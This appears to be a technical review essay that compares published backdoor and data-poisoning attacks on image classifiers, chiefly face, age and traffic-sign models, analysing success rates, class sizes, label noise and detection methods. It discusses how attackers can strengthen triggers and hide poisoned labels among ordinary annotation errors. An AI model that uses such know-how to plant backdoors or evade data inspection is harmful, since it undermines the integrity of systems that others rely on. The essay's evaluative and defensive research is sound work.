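In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained face recognition models to tell ten volunteers apart. On photographs without a trigger, the models were 99% to 100% accurate, yet the table of results gives an attack success rate of 10%. Models this accurate would rarely mistake someone else for the target person, so the 10% probably comes from counting the target person's own photographs, about a tenth of the total, as successes.

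With eight age ranges, the distortion can be just as large. Pasquini and Böhme define the attack success rate over all images with the trigger and do not mention leaving any out, so their 40% no-trigger target rate may include infants whom the model classified correctly. If an eighth of the 1,000 images showed children aged 0 to 2 and the model always classified them correctly, the no-trigger target rate among the other images would be 31%, not 40%, and the attack success rate would be 83%, not 85%.

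In this special case the corrected figure would still be 0.75. The infants are in the target class both with and without the trigger, so they add nothing to s − b or to 1 − b. But a real age classifier gets some infants wrong, and a trigger that moves them into 0–2 corrects a mistake but is counted as a successful attack. The same thing happens in the ten-face example with face I, which is over 40 and which the classifier places in the right range only when the trigger is present. With all ten faces included, the formula gives 83% instead of 80%.

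### Testing the trigger on a clean model

Running the stamped images through a clean model tests whether the trigger would also have caused a model without a backdoor to misclassify them, which the no-trigger target rate doesn't measure. The same check separates backdoors from adversarial examples.

Separating the two matters most when the attacker has computed the trigger to influence a network. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes triggers that are small changes calculated to push an image towards the target class. On a classifier trained on clean data, they already succeeded 41% to 76% of the time, depending on which other network had generated them. Poisoning 1% of the training set raised this to between 82% and 97%. The backdoor added 34 points on average, much less than the final success rates suggest. The triggers for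 the face recogniser and the age classifier were also optimised on the original networks, so it would be worth testing them on clean classifiers too.

Even an arbitrary trigger will seem to succeed sometimes, because a clean model confuses similar classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, call the rate of these apparent successes the clean-label floor and measure it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. A model trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer, but 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. They conclude that attack success rates for different pairs of classes cannot be compared without this floor. The floor for neighbouring age ranges is presumably closer to the one for dogs and cats than to the one for trucks and deer.

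A full test would therefore report four rates, all for images from outside the target class:

| Share assigned to the target class | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary confusion | Ordinary confusion and any effect of the trigger alone |
| Backdoored model | No-trigger target rate | Attack success rate |

The difference between the two rates in the first column measures how much the attack biases the model even without the trigger. This difference was 32 points for the small faces in the recogniser's test.

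### Two results for one age attack

Liu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 100% for the age classifier with a square trigger, while Pasquini and Böhme found less than 85%. With 1,000 images, random variation would account for only about two points of that gap. Both teams define the rate over all stamped images, so a difference in definition doesn't explain the gap either.

Pasquini and Böhme say that they used the original team's published image sets, and that team had found 100% both on Adience and on a separate collection of strangers' faces. The choice of test images could still matter, but a different selection would have to be harder than both.

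Image compression looks like a weaker candidate. Pasquini and Böhme took their procedure, including the JPEG step, from the original work, and omitting that step changed the recogniser's results by less than two points. But they report no such comparison for age, and the age trigger is a different pattern that compression might degrade more.

The released model may not be the one behind the published figure. The project's public repository contains a single backdoored age classifier, whose trigger targets the FC6 layer. The original experiments covered many settings and several layers, and at least one used an age model attacked at a different layer. Still, the lowest attack success rate in the detailed age results was 86.1%, so the released model would have to have a lower rate than every version listed there.

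Another possibility is that the images were prepared incorrectly. According to the repository, the age classifier needs images with their colour channels in a different order, which makes them look strange to a person. The repository offers the images in both forms, but *Trembling triggers* does not mention this step. Using faces with the wrong colours would probably have lowered clean accuracy, and the figure of about 55% for the original model agrees with the published 55.8%. This agreement suggests the faces were prepared correctly only if Pasquini and Böhme measured the 55% themselves. Even then, it would not show whether a trigger with the wrong colours had been added to a correctly prepared face.

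The trigger's opacity may also have differed. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a way to detect backdoors, tested both released face recognisers on 10,000 photographs from the collection used to train them. The attack success rate for the square trigger was 99.9%, compared with 89% in Pasquini and Böhme's test. For the watermark it was 97.6%, although the original paper reports 59.1%. The size Wang and colleagues give for the square corresponds to 59 by 59 fully opaque pixels, whereas Pasquini and Böhme used 70% opacity. The difference in opacity could explain much of the gap between the two success rates for the square, but so could the photographs, some of which the model may have seen in training. For the age classifier, 70% opacity would weaken the attack only if the released version had learned a more opaque trigger.

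A mismatch in the trigger can produce a gap of this size. Dey and Islam tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 99.9% and got 32.4%, though their clean accuracy of 89.94% nearly matched the published 89.91%. They had put the trigger in one corner of the image, while the published result used all four.

Yet the two age tests also seem to disagree about images without a trigger. In every setting that Liu and colleagues list for age, the backdoored model placed about a fifth or more of the clean images in a range next to the correct one. Pasquini and Böhme found that almost all mistakes went to 0–2, and the only range next to that is 4–6. For both findings to hold on the same images, about a fifth of the test set would have to be misclassified children aged 4 to 6, which seems unlikely with eight age ranges. A trigger with the wrong opacity or colours can't explain this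 disagreement, because clean images don't contain the trigger. The disagreement suggests a difference in one or more of the test images, their preparation and the released model.

The repository also includes test images that already carry the trigger. Running the released age classifier on them would help explain the difference. A result near 100% would suggest that the difference arose when Pasquini and Böhme prepared their own images, while a result below 85% would suggest that it came from the released files.

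## The number and size of classes

A recogniser with 2,622 people and an age classifier with eight ranges differ in the number of classes, the number of images in each class, how evenly the images are spread across the classes, and the share of the target class that a given number of poisoned images makes up. These quantities usually change together. Dividing the same collection into more classes leaves fewer images in each, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of the target class.

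### The same 200 images in large and small classes

Suppose a training set has N clean images in K equal classes, and an attacker adds P poisoned images, all labelled with the target class. The poisoned share of the target class is:

P / (P + N/K)

With 20,000 clean images and 200 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is 1% however many classes there are. If there are eight equal classes, the target class has 2,500 clean images, and the poisoned share of that class is 200 / 2,700, or about 7%. If there are 2,622 classes, the average class has only 7.6 clean images, and the share is 200 / 207.6, or about 96%.

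| Clean images | Classes | Clean images in the target class | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8, equal | 2,500 | 1% | 7% |
| 20,000 | 8, unequal | 250 | 1% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 2,622, equal | 7.6 | 1% | 96% |
| 6,555,000 | 2,622, equal | 2,500 | 0.003% | 7% |

The second row has the same number of classes as the first, but its target class is rare. In the last row, the recogniser has as many images per class as the age classifier. That takes more than 6.5 million photographs, and the poisoning rate falls by a factor of more than 300. Changing the number of equal-sized classes therefore also changes either the size of the collection or the size of each class.

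All this assumes dirty-label poisoning. A clean-label attacker can poison only the target class's own images, and there are 2,500 of these in the first row but only seven or eight in the third.

### Number or percentage

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) gives some evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell matching pairs, such as a picture and its caption, from pairs that don't match. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed high up to a million training examples and then declined. The poisoning rate therefore matters once it is low enough, at least when the attacker has few poisoned examples.

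In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. They tested four attacks, two with triggers and two aimed at a single image, and found no consistent trend in success. They conclude that the percentage of poisoned data alone is not enough to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes. Success also depended heavily on the pair of classes, so a difference in success between two target classes may not be due to their size.

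### Eight classes from three attributes

Most backdoor experiments on face attributes use the same eight-class version of CelebA. CelebA's 40 yes-or-no labels don't form a single set of classes, because one face can be smiling, young and blond at once. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) follows a suggestion by Salem and colleagues (2020). It takes the three attributes with the most even split between yes and no, which are heavy makeup, mouth slightly open and smiling, and treats each of their eight combinations as a class. For example, one class contains people who wear heavy makeup and smile with their mouths closed.

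There are eight classes, the same number as Adience's age ranges, but these classes have no order, so there is no equivalent of one-off accuracy. Although each attribute is fairly balanced, the classes are unlikely to be equal in size, because people often open their mouths when they smile. A single wrong attribute makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each attribute right 92.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would choose the right class for 0.924³, or 79%, of the images.

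That is about the accuracy researchers report. WaNet's trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole image that people find hard to see. The attacker controls training and shows the network correctly labelled images with other random warps, so that it learns to react only to the chosen warp. On CelebA, Nguyen and Tran report a clean accuracy of 78.99% and an attack success rate of 99.33% in their table, but they give the clean accuracy as 79.77% in their text.

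In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) used the same eight classes. Their attacker also controls training and uses a second network to create a separate trigger for each image, which changes a small share of the colour values by one step out of 255. They compared this attack with a coloured square in the style of BadNets and with ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image. Both teams also tested their attacks on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

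| Attack | CelebA: clean accuracy | CelebA: ASR | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, tested by Nguyen and Tran | 78.99% | 99.33% | 98.97% | 98.78% |
| None, tested by Zhong and colleagues | 79.70% | – | 98.06% | – |
| Coloured square | 79.06% | 100% | 98.07% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 79.10% | 99.88% | 98.04% | 99.98% |
| Zhong and colleagues' attack | 79.17% | 99.96% | 97.61% | 99.87% |

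The classifier's own errors can't explain attack success rates this high. Even if the classifier assigned 20% of CelebA images to the target class without the trigger, correcting for this would lower WaNet's success rate only to 99.2%.

The attacks worked as well with 43 classes as with eight, but this doesn't show that the number of classes makes no difference. The attacks were so strong that any difference would have been hard to see. For the square and ISSBA, Zhong and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10%. In CelebA, with 162,084 training images, that is about 16,000 poisoned images, which would make up a little under half of an average-sized target class. In GTSRB, it is about 3,900 images, or roughly four fifths of the class. A test with far fewer poisoned images would be more informative.

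### Subtle triggers on small identity datasets

Subtle triggers did much worse in some tests on identity. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) proposes makeup as a trigger and compares it with six earlier attacks on face recognisers. The tests used 62 people with 72 photographs each from the PubFig dataset, and 270 people with 500 each from the larger VGGFace2. The table gives the average attack success rate over three networks.

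| Attack | PubFig: 62 people, 72 images each | VGGFace2: 270 people, 500 images each |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 100% | 99.56% |
| Blend (second picture mixed in) | 100% | 100% |
| MakeupAttack | 96.03% | 99.83% |
| ISSBA | 58.06% | 100% |
| WaNet | 23.58% | 99.88% |
| Refool (artificial reflections, clean-label) | 24.99% | 68.08% |
| SIG (faint stripes, clean-label) | 11.06% | 49.04% |

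More classes do not necessarily protect a model from WaNet. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on eight attribute classes and 24% of the time on 62 identities, but it almost always worked on the VGGFace2 set, which had more than four times as many classes as the 62-identity set. Sun and colleagues blame the failures of WaNet and ISSBA on too few samples. Their explanation fits the direction of the results, since the VGGFace2 set has about seven times as many images per person as the 62-identity set and 30 times as many in total.

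At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker had about 450 poisoned images in PubFig and 13,500 in VGGFace2. WaNet failed on PubFig even though the 450 would have made up about 86% of the target class, so the number of poisoned images looks like a better explanation than their share. But the network also had fewer clean faces from which to learn ordinary variation, and WaNet models averaged 80.7% clean accuracy on PubFig, compared with 89.0% for clean models. The comparison between the two datasets therefore doesn't settle whether the shortage of poisoned images or the shortage of clean faces matters.

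A shortage of samples can't be the whole explanation either. On the same PubFig photographs, ISSBA succeeded 99.3% of the time with a ResNet-50 network but only 11.1% with VGG-16. Sun and colleagues also say they left out attacks that require control of training, so their version of WaNet was presumably weaker than the one that reached 99% on CelebA.

Sun and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack, but one person's 72 photographs are only 1.6% of the PubFig set. The clean-label attacks, SIG and Refool, could not have reached 10% without poisoning other people's photographs, and then they would no longer be clean-label.

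### Unequal classes

Real image collections often have a long-tailed distribution, with a few large classes and many small ones. Collections labelled by age may well be like this, with many young adults and few people over 80. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on versions of two standard image collections that they had altered to have unequal class sizes, in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*. CIFAR10-LT has ten classes, and the largest has 50 times as many images as the smallest. CIFAR100-LT has 100 classes, and the largest has ten times as many images as the smallest.

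The classes were sorted by size into three groups, and target classes were chosen from each. The table compares large and small target classes for four existing attacks. IAB, like ISSBA, makes a separate trigger for each image. The label-consistent attack first distorts images of the target class to make them harder to recognise, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

| Attack | CIFAR10-LT: large target | CIFAR10-LT: small target | CIFAR100-LT: large target | CIFAR100-LT: small target |
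|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAB (dirty-label) | 93.5% | 93.9% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| WaNet (dirty-label) | 95.1% | 96.6% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 86.7% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 4.6% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 90.8% | 41.4% | 95.5% | 90.1% |

The size of the target class hardly affected the dirty-label attacks. Pang and colleagues suggest that a small class can make the attack easier, because poisoned images outnumber the clean ones and the network readily learns to associate the trigger with the label. The clean-label attacks mostly did much worse on small classes, because these didn't contain enough images to poison.

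Pang and colleagues write that the problem is especially obvious on CIFAR100-LT, where the small classes are even smaller. That is true of the label-consistent attack but not of SIG, which lost only five points there, likely because it was run with stronger settings. According to the supplementary material for the 2026 version of *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, SIG altered 50% of the target class on CIFAR10-LT, but 80% on CIFAR100-LT, with stripes twice as strong. At those rates, a class of 100 images would have provided 50 poisoned ones on CIFAR10-LT, and a class of 50 would have provided 40 on CIFAR100-LT. The stronger trigger and larger share apparently made up for the smaller number of images, so comparing the two datasets isn't a fair test of the effect of class size.

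Imbalance could also matter for the source classes, whose images the attacker wants the model to misclassify. An attacker who picks images at random will poison few from rare classes, and Pang and colleagues expected this to make attacks on those classes less successful. Their main results show little sign of this effect. With a large target class in CIFAR10-LT, IAB succeeded on 94.4% of images from large classes and 92.3% from small ones. When the researchers added logit adjustment, a training method that compensates for unequal class sizes, IAB's success rate fell to 89.2% for large source classes and 64.1% for small ones, according to the 2026 supplement. But the same adjustment raised SIG's success on small target classes from 41.4% to 72.8%, so correcting the imbalance is not a dependable defence.

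Another result in the supplement bears on WaNet's failure with PubFig. On ImageNet10-LT, which has more complex photographs in ten classes of unequal size, WaNet's average success rate was only 26.8%, while IAB's was 96.7%. WaNet can evidently fail with about as many classes as an age classifier has.

Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of class size in *Wicked Oddities*, using the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, whose classes already differ in size. Their attacker supplies the images for a single class and adds SIG's stripes to 10% of them without changing any labels. The attacker chooses which images to alter either at random or by using a pretrained network to find the ones least like the rest of the class.

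| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | ASR, random choice | ASR, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.7% | 24.4% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.3% | 27.8% |

The two larger classes were clearly easier to attack, but the smallest was easier than the one twice its size. Each row is a different traffic sign, and some signs may be easier to attack for reasons unrelated to size. The poisoned share of the target class was 10% throughout, so it can't explain the differences. The number of poisoned images fell from 150 to 15, which probably explains much of the overall decline in attack success.

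Nguyen and colleagues also attacked a recogniser of 50 people from PubFig, where the target person had 322 training photographs. SIG succeeded 13.2% of the time when they altered a random 20% of those photographs and 29.3% when they altered half, or 161 images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 50.3% of the time when they altered 5% of a class, or 250 images. The two tests used different kinds of pictures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is another case in which more poisoned images went with a higher success rate, even though they made up a much smaller share of the class.

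This suggests that a rare age range, such as the very old, would be a difficult target for a clean-label attacker, but a dirty-label attacker could fill that range with relabelled pictures of younger people.

### Where the poisoned images come from

The number of classes also limits how widely an attacker can spread the trigger. In the example with 200 poisoned images, an attacker poisoning an age classifier with eight ranges could take about 29 images from each of the seven ranges other than the target. If the classes are 2,622 people, 200 images could cover fewer than 8% of the people other than the target.

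In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10 and about 4,200 photographs of five kinds of flower to test whether this variety matters. They took poisoned images either from one source class or from every class except the target, keeping the total number the same. The poisoned images replaced a tenth of the target class, so its size didn't change either.

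| Network | Flowers: one source | Flowers: all sources | CIFAR-10: one source | CIFAR-10: all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 72% | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | 37% | 71% | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 13% | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Using all the sources gave a higher attack success rate in every case, with little change in clean accuracy. Truong and colleagues suspect that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image that share a label. If the trigger appears only on roses, the network may learn that a rose with a square is a tulip but learn nothing about a daisy with a square.

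How much of the gap this explains depends on the test images. Truong and colleagues describe a test set that leaves out only the target class, which suggests that the single-source backdoors were also tested on classes that never carried the trigger in training. If so, a backdoor that worked perfectly on its source class and nowhere else would score about 11% on CIFAR-10, which has nine possible sources, and about 25% on flowers, which has four. All three CIFAR-10 networks scored well above 11%, so the trigger must also have worked on some other classes. NasNet-Mobile's 13% on flowers means that the attack often failed even on its source class.

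Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, found the same pattern. They poisoned 1,000 images, 2% of the training set, and the attack success rate fell as those images came from fewer classes. They argue that a network uses the ordinary content of a poisoned image as well as the trigger, so the attack weakens when that content differs at test time.

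An attacker may not need the backdoor to work on every source class. Someone who wants 16-year-olds to pass as adults cares about only one or two age ranges, and an average success rate over all ranges would understate how well the attack works for that purpose. Tests of age classifiers should therefore report the attack success rate for each source age range.

### Changing only the number of classes

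No published backdoor experiment appears to vary only the number of classes. The closest is probably *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), which describes a backdoor meant to make a classifier assign any image to any class. Each class has its own trigger, a small grid of black and white squares. Similar classes have similar grids, so learning one trigger helps the network learn others. The paper compares this with an ordinary attack that gives each class an unrelated random pattern. All the image collections come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

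| Classes | Images per class | Poisoned images per class | ASR, related triggers | ASR, unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,300 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | About 1,300 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | About 1,300 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | About 1,500 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | About 1,400 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | About 1,300 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

In the last three rows, the attack gets much weaker as the number of classes triples, but the number of poisoned images per class also falls from six to two, because Schneider and colleagues used 12,000 poisoned images each time. The unrelated triggers worked with six or eight poisoned images per class and failed with five or fewer, whether there were 1,000 classes or 6,000. This suggests that the attack weakened because each class had fewer poisoned images.

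Comparing the first and last rows comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of classes, because the numbers of images and poisoned images per class are about the same. With related triggers, the attack success rate was 80% for 1,000 classes and 47% for 6,000, but the researchers used a larger network and a shorter training schedule for the 6,000 classes. Their grids had only 30 squares, which they considered too few to distinguish even 1,000 classes fully. An attack with a single target class does not have this problem, so the drop may have little relevance to classifiers of age or identity.

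UTKFace labels age in single years, which would allow a better test. Researchers could make "60 and over" the target class and divide everyone younger into two ranges, then four, then eight. The photographs, the poisoned images and the target class would stay the same, so the poisoned share of the target class would no longer change with the number of classes. The younger ranges would still shrink, and clean accuracy would probably fall.

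## Noisy and ambiguous labels

Narrower age ranges would also produce more wrong labels. If an annotator takes a 23-year-old for 26, the label is wrong when the correct range is 20–24 but right when it is 20–39. Simple arithmetic and a handful of experiments suggest that wrong labels do little to stop a network from learning a trigger, but can make the poisoned images harder to find.

Some labelling errors are random, such as a mistyped number, while others depend on the face. A 24-year-old can easily pass for 26, for example, and be put in the neighbouring age range. Attributes such as happiness and makeup are partly a matter of opinion, so there may be no single right label. According to *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019), the labels for APPA-REAL, a collection of almost 8,000 images, include "slightly happy", "very subtle makeup" and "not clear".

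An attacker can also change labels on purpose. A single changed label may look like any other mistake, and only a pattern across many images distinguishes tampering from error.

### How datasets get their age labels

Most of the methods below come from Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*.

| Dataset | Source of the age label | Known weakness |
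|---|---|---|
| AgeDB, CACD2000 | Year of the photograph minus year of birth | Either year can be wrong |
| AFAD | The same subtraction, using a social network's data | Nobody verified the users' ages |
| MORPH | Legal age | Some people have several birthdates |
| UTKFace | Estimate by a network called DEX, which people then checked | The age is still a judgement from a photograph |
| Adience | Age as people perceive it | Perceived age can differ from real age |
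| IMDB-WIKI | Calculated from data on film stars and other celebrities | The label often belongs to someone else in the picture |

Even official records contain mistakes. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) describes a person in MORPH-II whose recorded birthdates are 32 years apart, and others whose recorded ages decrease in later photographs.

IMDB-WIKI has more than half a million images, and its label errors are systematic. *FP-Age* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2021) traced many of them to the face detector, which tended to select large, frontal, middle-aged faces in group photographs. A middle-aged face could therefore be labelled with the age of someone else in the picture.

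Two research teams have cleaned these labels. Paplhám and Franc trained the same network on each team's version and found similar average errors across seven other datasets, 6.28 and 6.36 years, but on one of the seven, FG-NET, the errors were 10.32 and 6.09 years. Two versions with similar average errors can evidently give very different errors for some kinds of face.

These accounts describe the errors but don't establish what share of the labels in Adience or UTKFace is wrong. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) sorts UTKFace's exact ages into four broad groups because of doubts about their accuracy. *AgeBooth* (2025) indicates the likely size of errors in software-generated labels, reporting that MiVOLO's age estimates are off by an average of 3.65 years on everyday photographs.

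Whether a label is wrong also depends on what it is supposed to record. A photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine someone's real age. But Paplhám and Franc point out that a model could in principle predict the label perfectly if it is defined as the average guess of many observers. *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) reports that more than ten people guessed the age of the person in each image of the ChaLearn dataset, and that their guesses varied more for older faces.

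### Why random noise need not drown a trigger

Take an invented training set of 10,000 images in eight equal age ranges, with 1,250 images in each. Suppose random errors move 10% of the images in every range, spreading them evenly over the other seven. The number of innocent images that land wrongly in the target class is:

7 × 1,250 × 0.10 × 1/7 = 125

An attacker now adds 100 images of people from other age ranges, each with a trigger and the target label. The accidental label errors outnumber these poisoned images but share no feature that predicts the target class. A mislabelled six-year-old looks like more than a thousand correctly labelled children, so the network can fit the wrong label only by memorising that picture. The poisoned images all contain the trigger, which predicts their label perfectly, so the network can fit them all with a single rule.

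The rule survives even if the random errors affect the poisoned images too. At 10% noise, 90 of the 100 keep the target label, and each of the other seven classes receives one or two. In general, with K classes and a share p of the labels changed evenly, the target remains the most common label among images with the trigger as long as:

1 − p > p / (K − 1), or p < (K − 1) / K

The limit is 87.5% for eight age ranges and 50% for a yes-or-no attribute such as smiling. These limits are calculated by counting labels rather than measured in an experiment, and a real network would probably fail to learn the trigger even at rates far below them.

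Label errors between neighbouring age ranges are easier to learn than random ones because the faces look similar. If many 24-year-olds are labelled "25 to 32", the network may move its boundary between the two ranges. This makes it less accurate on ordinary faces but doesn't contradict the link between the trigger and the target class.

Noise makes the attack harder to investigate. A perfect filter for wrong labels would flag 225 images in the target class, of which 44% are poisoned, and 1,100 across the whole training set, of which only 9% are poisoned. Unless the trigger was visible, someone who checked a few dozen of these by hand might conclude that the annotators had been careless.

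### Attacks that change only labels

Some attacks leave no trigger in the training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) assumes that the attackers are crowd workers who can mislabel someone else's photographs but can't alter them.

The attackers first train their own model with an ordinary backdoor and record how its weights change. They then search for wrong labels on clean images that would push another network's weights in much the same direction. The trigger never appears in the victim's training images, but the trained network still responds to it.

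Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. In the main test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern meant to make the network classify trucks as deer.

| Labels changed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 90.7% |

The choice of images mattered, since relabelling random trucks took about ten times as many changes to produce a working backdoor. The choice of trigger mattered too. With a trigger of three altered pixels, the attack success rate was only 29.9% even with 1,500 wrong labels. With a different network, VGG-19, 1,000 wrong labels gave a success rate of 48.0%.

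Rong, Shen and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), using a trigger that some of the clean images already contained. They chose a particular pattern of brightness in one corner and gave the target label to the 5% of training images that showed it most strongly. They then tested images from other classes, including some that already had the pattern and some that they changed slightly to add it.

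| Dataset and network | ASR, feature already present | ASR, feature added |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

Ordinary images also trigger such a backdoor by accident. If 5% of them have the feature and the ResNet-20 misclassifies 90% of those, it will assign about 4.5% of unaltered images from other classes to the target class. This is an estimate from the published rates, but an owner who monitors accuracy might notice that many errors.

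A later attack changes far fewer labels and so causes fewer of these accidents. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) trains an image generator to find a natural variation that a network can learn easily, such as background colour. At test time, the generator redraws an image to include that variation. Changing 0.1% of the labels outside the target class, or about 45 labels, gave an attack success rate of 98.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, changing the same percentage gave a success rate of only 45.9%.

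None of the main tests in these three papers used faces. Jha and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and Xu and colleagues' six main datasets contain digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. We can only infer that the attacks would work on age or expression, but the inference is reasonable because crowd workers label faces too.

Voting would make the attack more expensive. FairFace accepted an age label when two of three workers agreed. If a share q of the workers colluded and the images were distributed at random, the colluders would have a majority on this share of the images:

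3q²(1 − q) + q³

When workers vote on each label, an attacker who controls a tenth of the workers would control 2.8% of the labels, and would need about a fifth of the workers to control a tenth of the labels. When Xu and colleagues limited the attacker to a tenth of CIFAR-10, their attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time, while the success rate of Jha and colleagues' attack fell to 20.4%. Voting therefore makes an attack harder but may not be enough to stop it.

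### Small shifts in age

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) points out that blatantly wrong labels look suspicious to anyone who inspects the data. An attacker who labels a toddler "60 to 100" therefore risks detection. A 24-year-old labeled "25 to 32" would hardly attract attention, because honest annotators and good software often make the same mistake. This seems almost certain for human inspectors, although it is inferred from ordinary error rates rather than from a test with poisoned age labels.

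The best measurements of how well software finds wrong labels come from images of animals and vehicles. Dey and Islam applied Jha and colleagues' label-only attack to CIFAR-10, then searched for the wrong labels with an image network trained without any of the labels. They compared a gross error, trucks labeled as deer, with a subtle one, dogs labeled as cats.

| | Trucks as deer | Dogs as cats |
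|---|---|---|
| ASR without filtering | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Correctly labelled images lost in catching 90% of the wrong labels | 69 | 2,082 |
| ASR after deleting nearly 3,000 suspects and retraining | 0.2% | 24.3% |

The subtle errors were about 30 times as hard to remove, and part of the backdoor survived. Dey and Islam also counted the images for which at least half of the most similar images already had the label an attacker would assign. They found 265 such images of dogs and none of trucks. Two other pairs of similar classes had only 72 and 82 such images, but about 24% of the attack survived there as well. The results therefore support the idea that similar classes hide the attack better than dissimilar ones, though only one dissimilar pair was tested. They don't show that the attack becomes harder to remove as classes become more similar.

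Similar classes also cause more false alarms. In *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a standard method called confident learning searched for random label errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10 and 71% on a set of ten dog breeds. Zhu and colleagues also tried moving images to the next class in the list, and several methods found fewer of these errors than of random ones. CIFAR-10's list is alphabetical, so birds became cats and cats became deer. These errors were probably harder to find because all the errors in a class went to the same wrong class, not because the classes were alike. Errors between neighbouring ages also go to one wrong class, and that class is similar to the correct one.

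With small shifts, the trigger may not move people far enough for the attacker. In Adience, the range after 15–20 is 25–32, so one step moves a 16-year-old into an adult range, but a 12-year-old needs two. Poisoned images from only the neighbouring ranges would also be less varied, and Truong and colleagues' tests suggest that this weakens a backdoor.

The network may also rely less on the trigger. If a poisoned face already looks almost old enough for the target class, the network can fit the false label by moving the age boundary slightly. This problem is more extreme in clean-label attacks. It is unknown how much it would reduce the success of an attack on an age classifier. The drop from 99.7% to 94.7% in Dey and Islam's test hints at a small loss, but the classes in that test are different animals and vehicles, and a clean model already mistakes some dogs for cats.

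### Noise and poison in the same training set

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on faces that varies both label noise and poisoning. Liu et al. and Pasquini and Böhme tested age classifiers trained on noisy data, but neither team varied the amount of noise. Any claim about how noise affects a trigger in an age classifier is therefore an inference.

Zhu and colleagues tested methods for finding bad training images on CIFAR-10, first with 4,500 poisoned images alone and then with wrong labels on another 10% of the data as well. The methods designed to find poison seemed to do much worse in the second test. One of them, SCAn, found 95.5% of the bad images in the first test but only 46.3% in the second.

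Most of that fall occurs because the second test also counted about 5,000 innocent errors, so a method that found all 4,500 poisoned images and no other errors would score only 47% (4,500 / 9,500). The table compares the measured scores with the scores expected if noise had no effect, that is, if each method still found the same share of the poisoned images and flagged innocent errors as often as it had flagged clean images.

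| Method | Poison only, measured | Poison and noise, expected | Poison and noise, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 95.5% | 46.7% | 46.3% |
| STRIP | 68.7% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| SPECTRE | 77.2% | 48.3% | 25.1% |
| D-BR | 51.1% | 27.8% | 10.7% |

SCAn and STRIP performed almost exactly as expected, while SPECTRE and D-BR did much worse. Of the four, only SCAn and STRIP had a separate set of clean images for comparison, so noise may hide poison mainly from methods that must estimate what is normal from the noisy data. These scores measure only detection, so they don't show whether the noise also weakened the trigger.

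Xu and colleagues tested five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, and none worked well against their label-only attack. They suggest that these methods are meant for random mistakes, whereas the attacker's labels follow a consistent pattern that the network can learn. The speed of learning fits this explanation, since their backdoor reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% after four passes through the training data, compared with 11 for BadNets.

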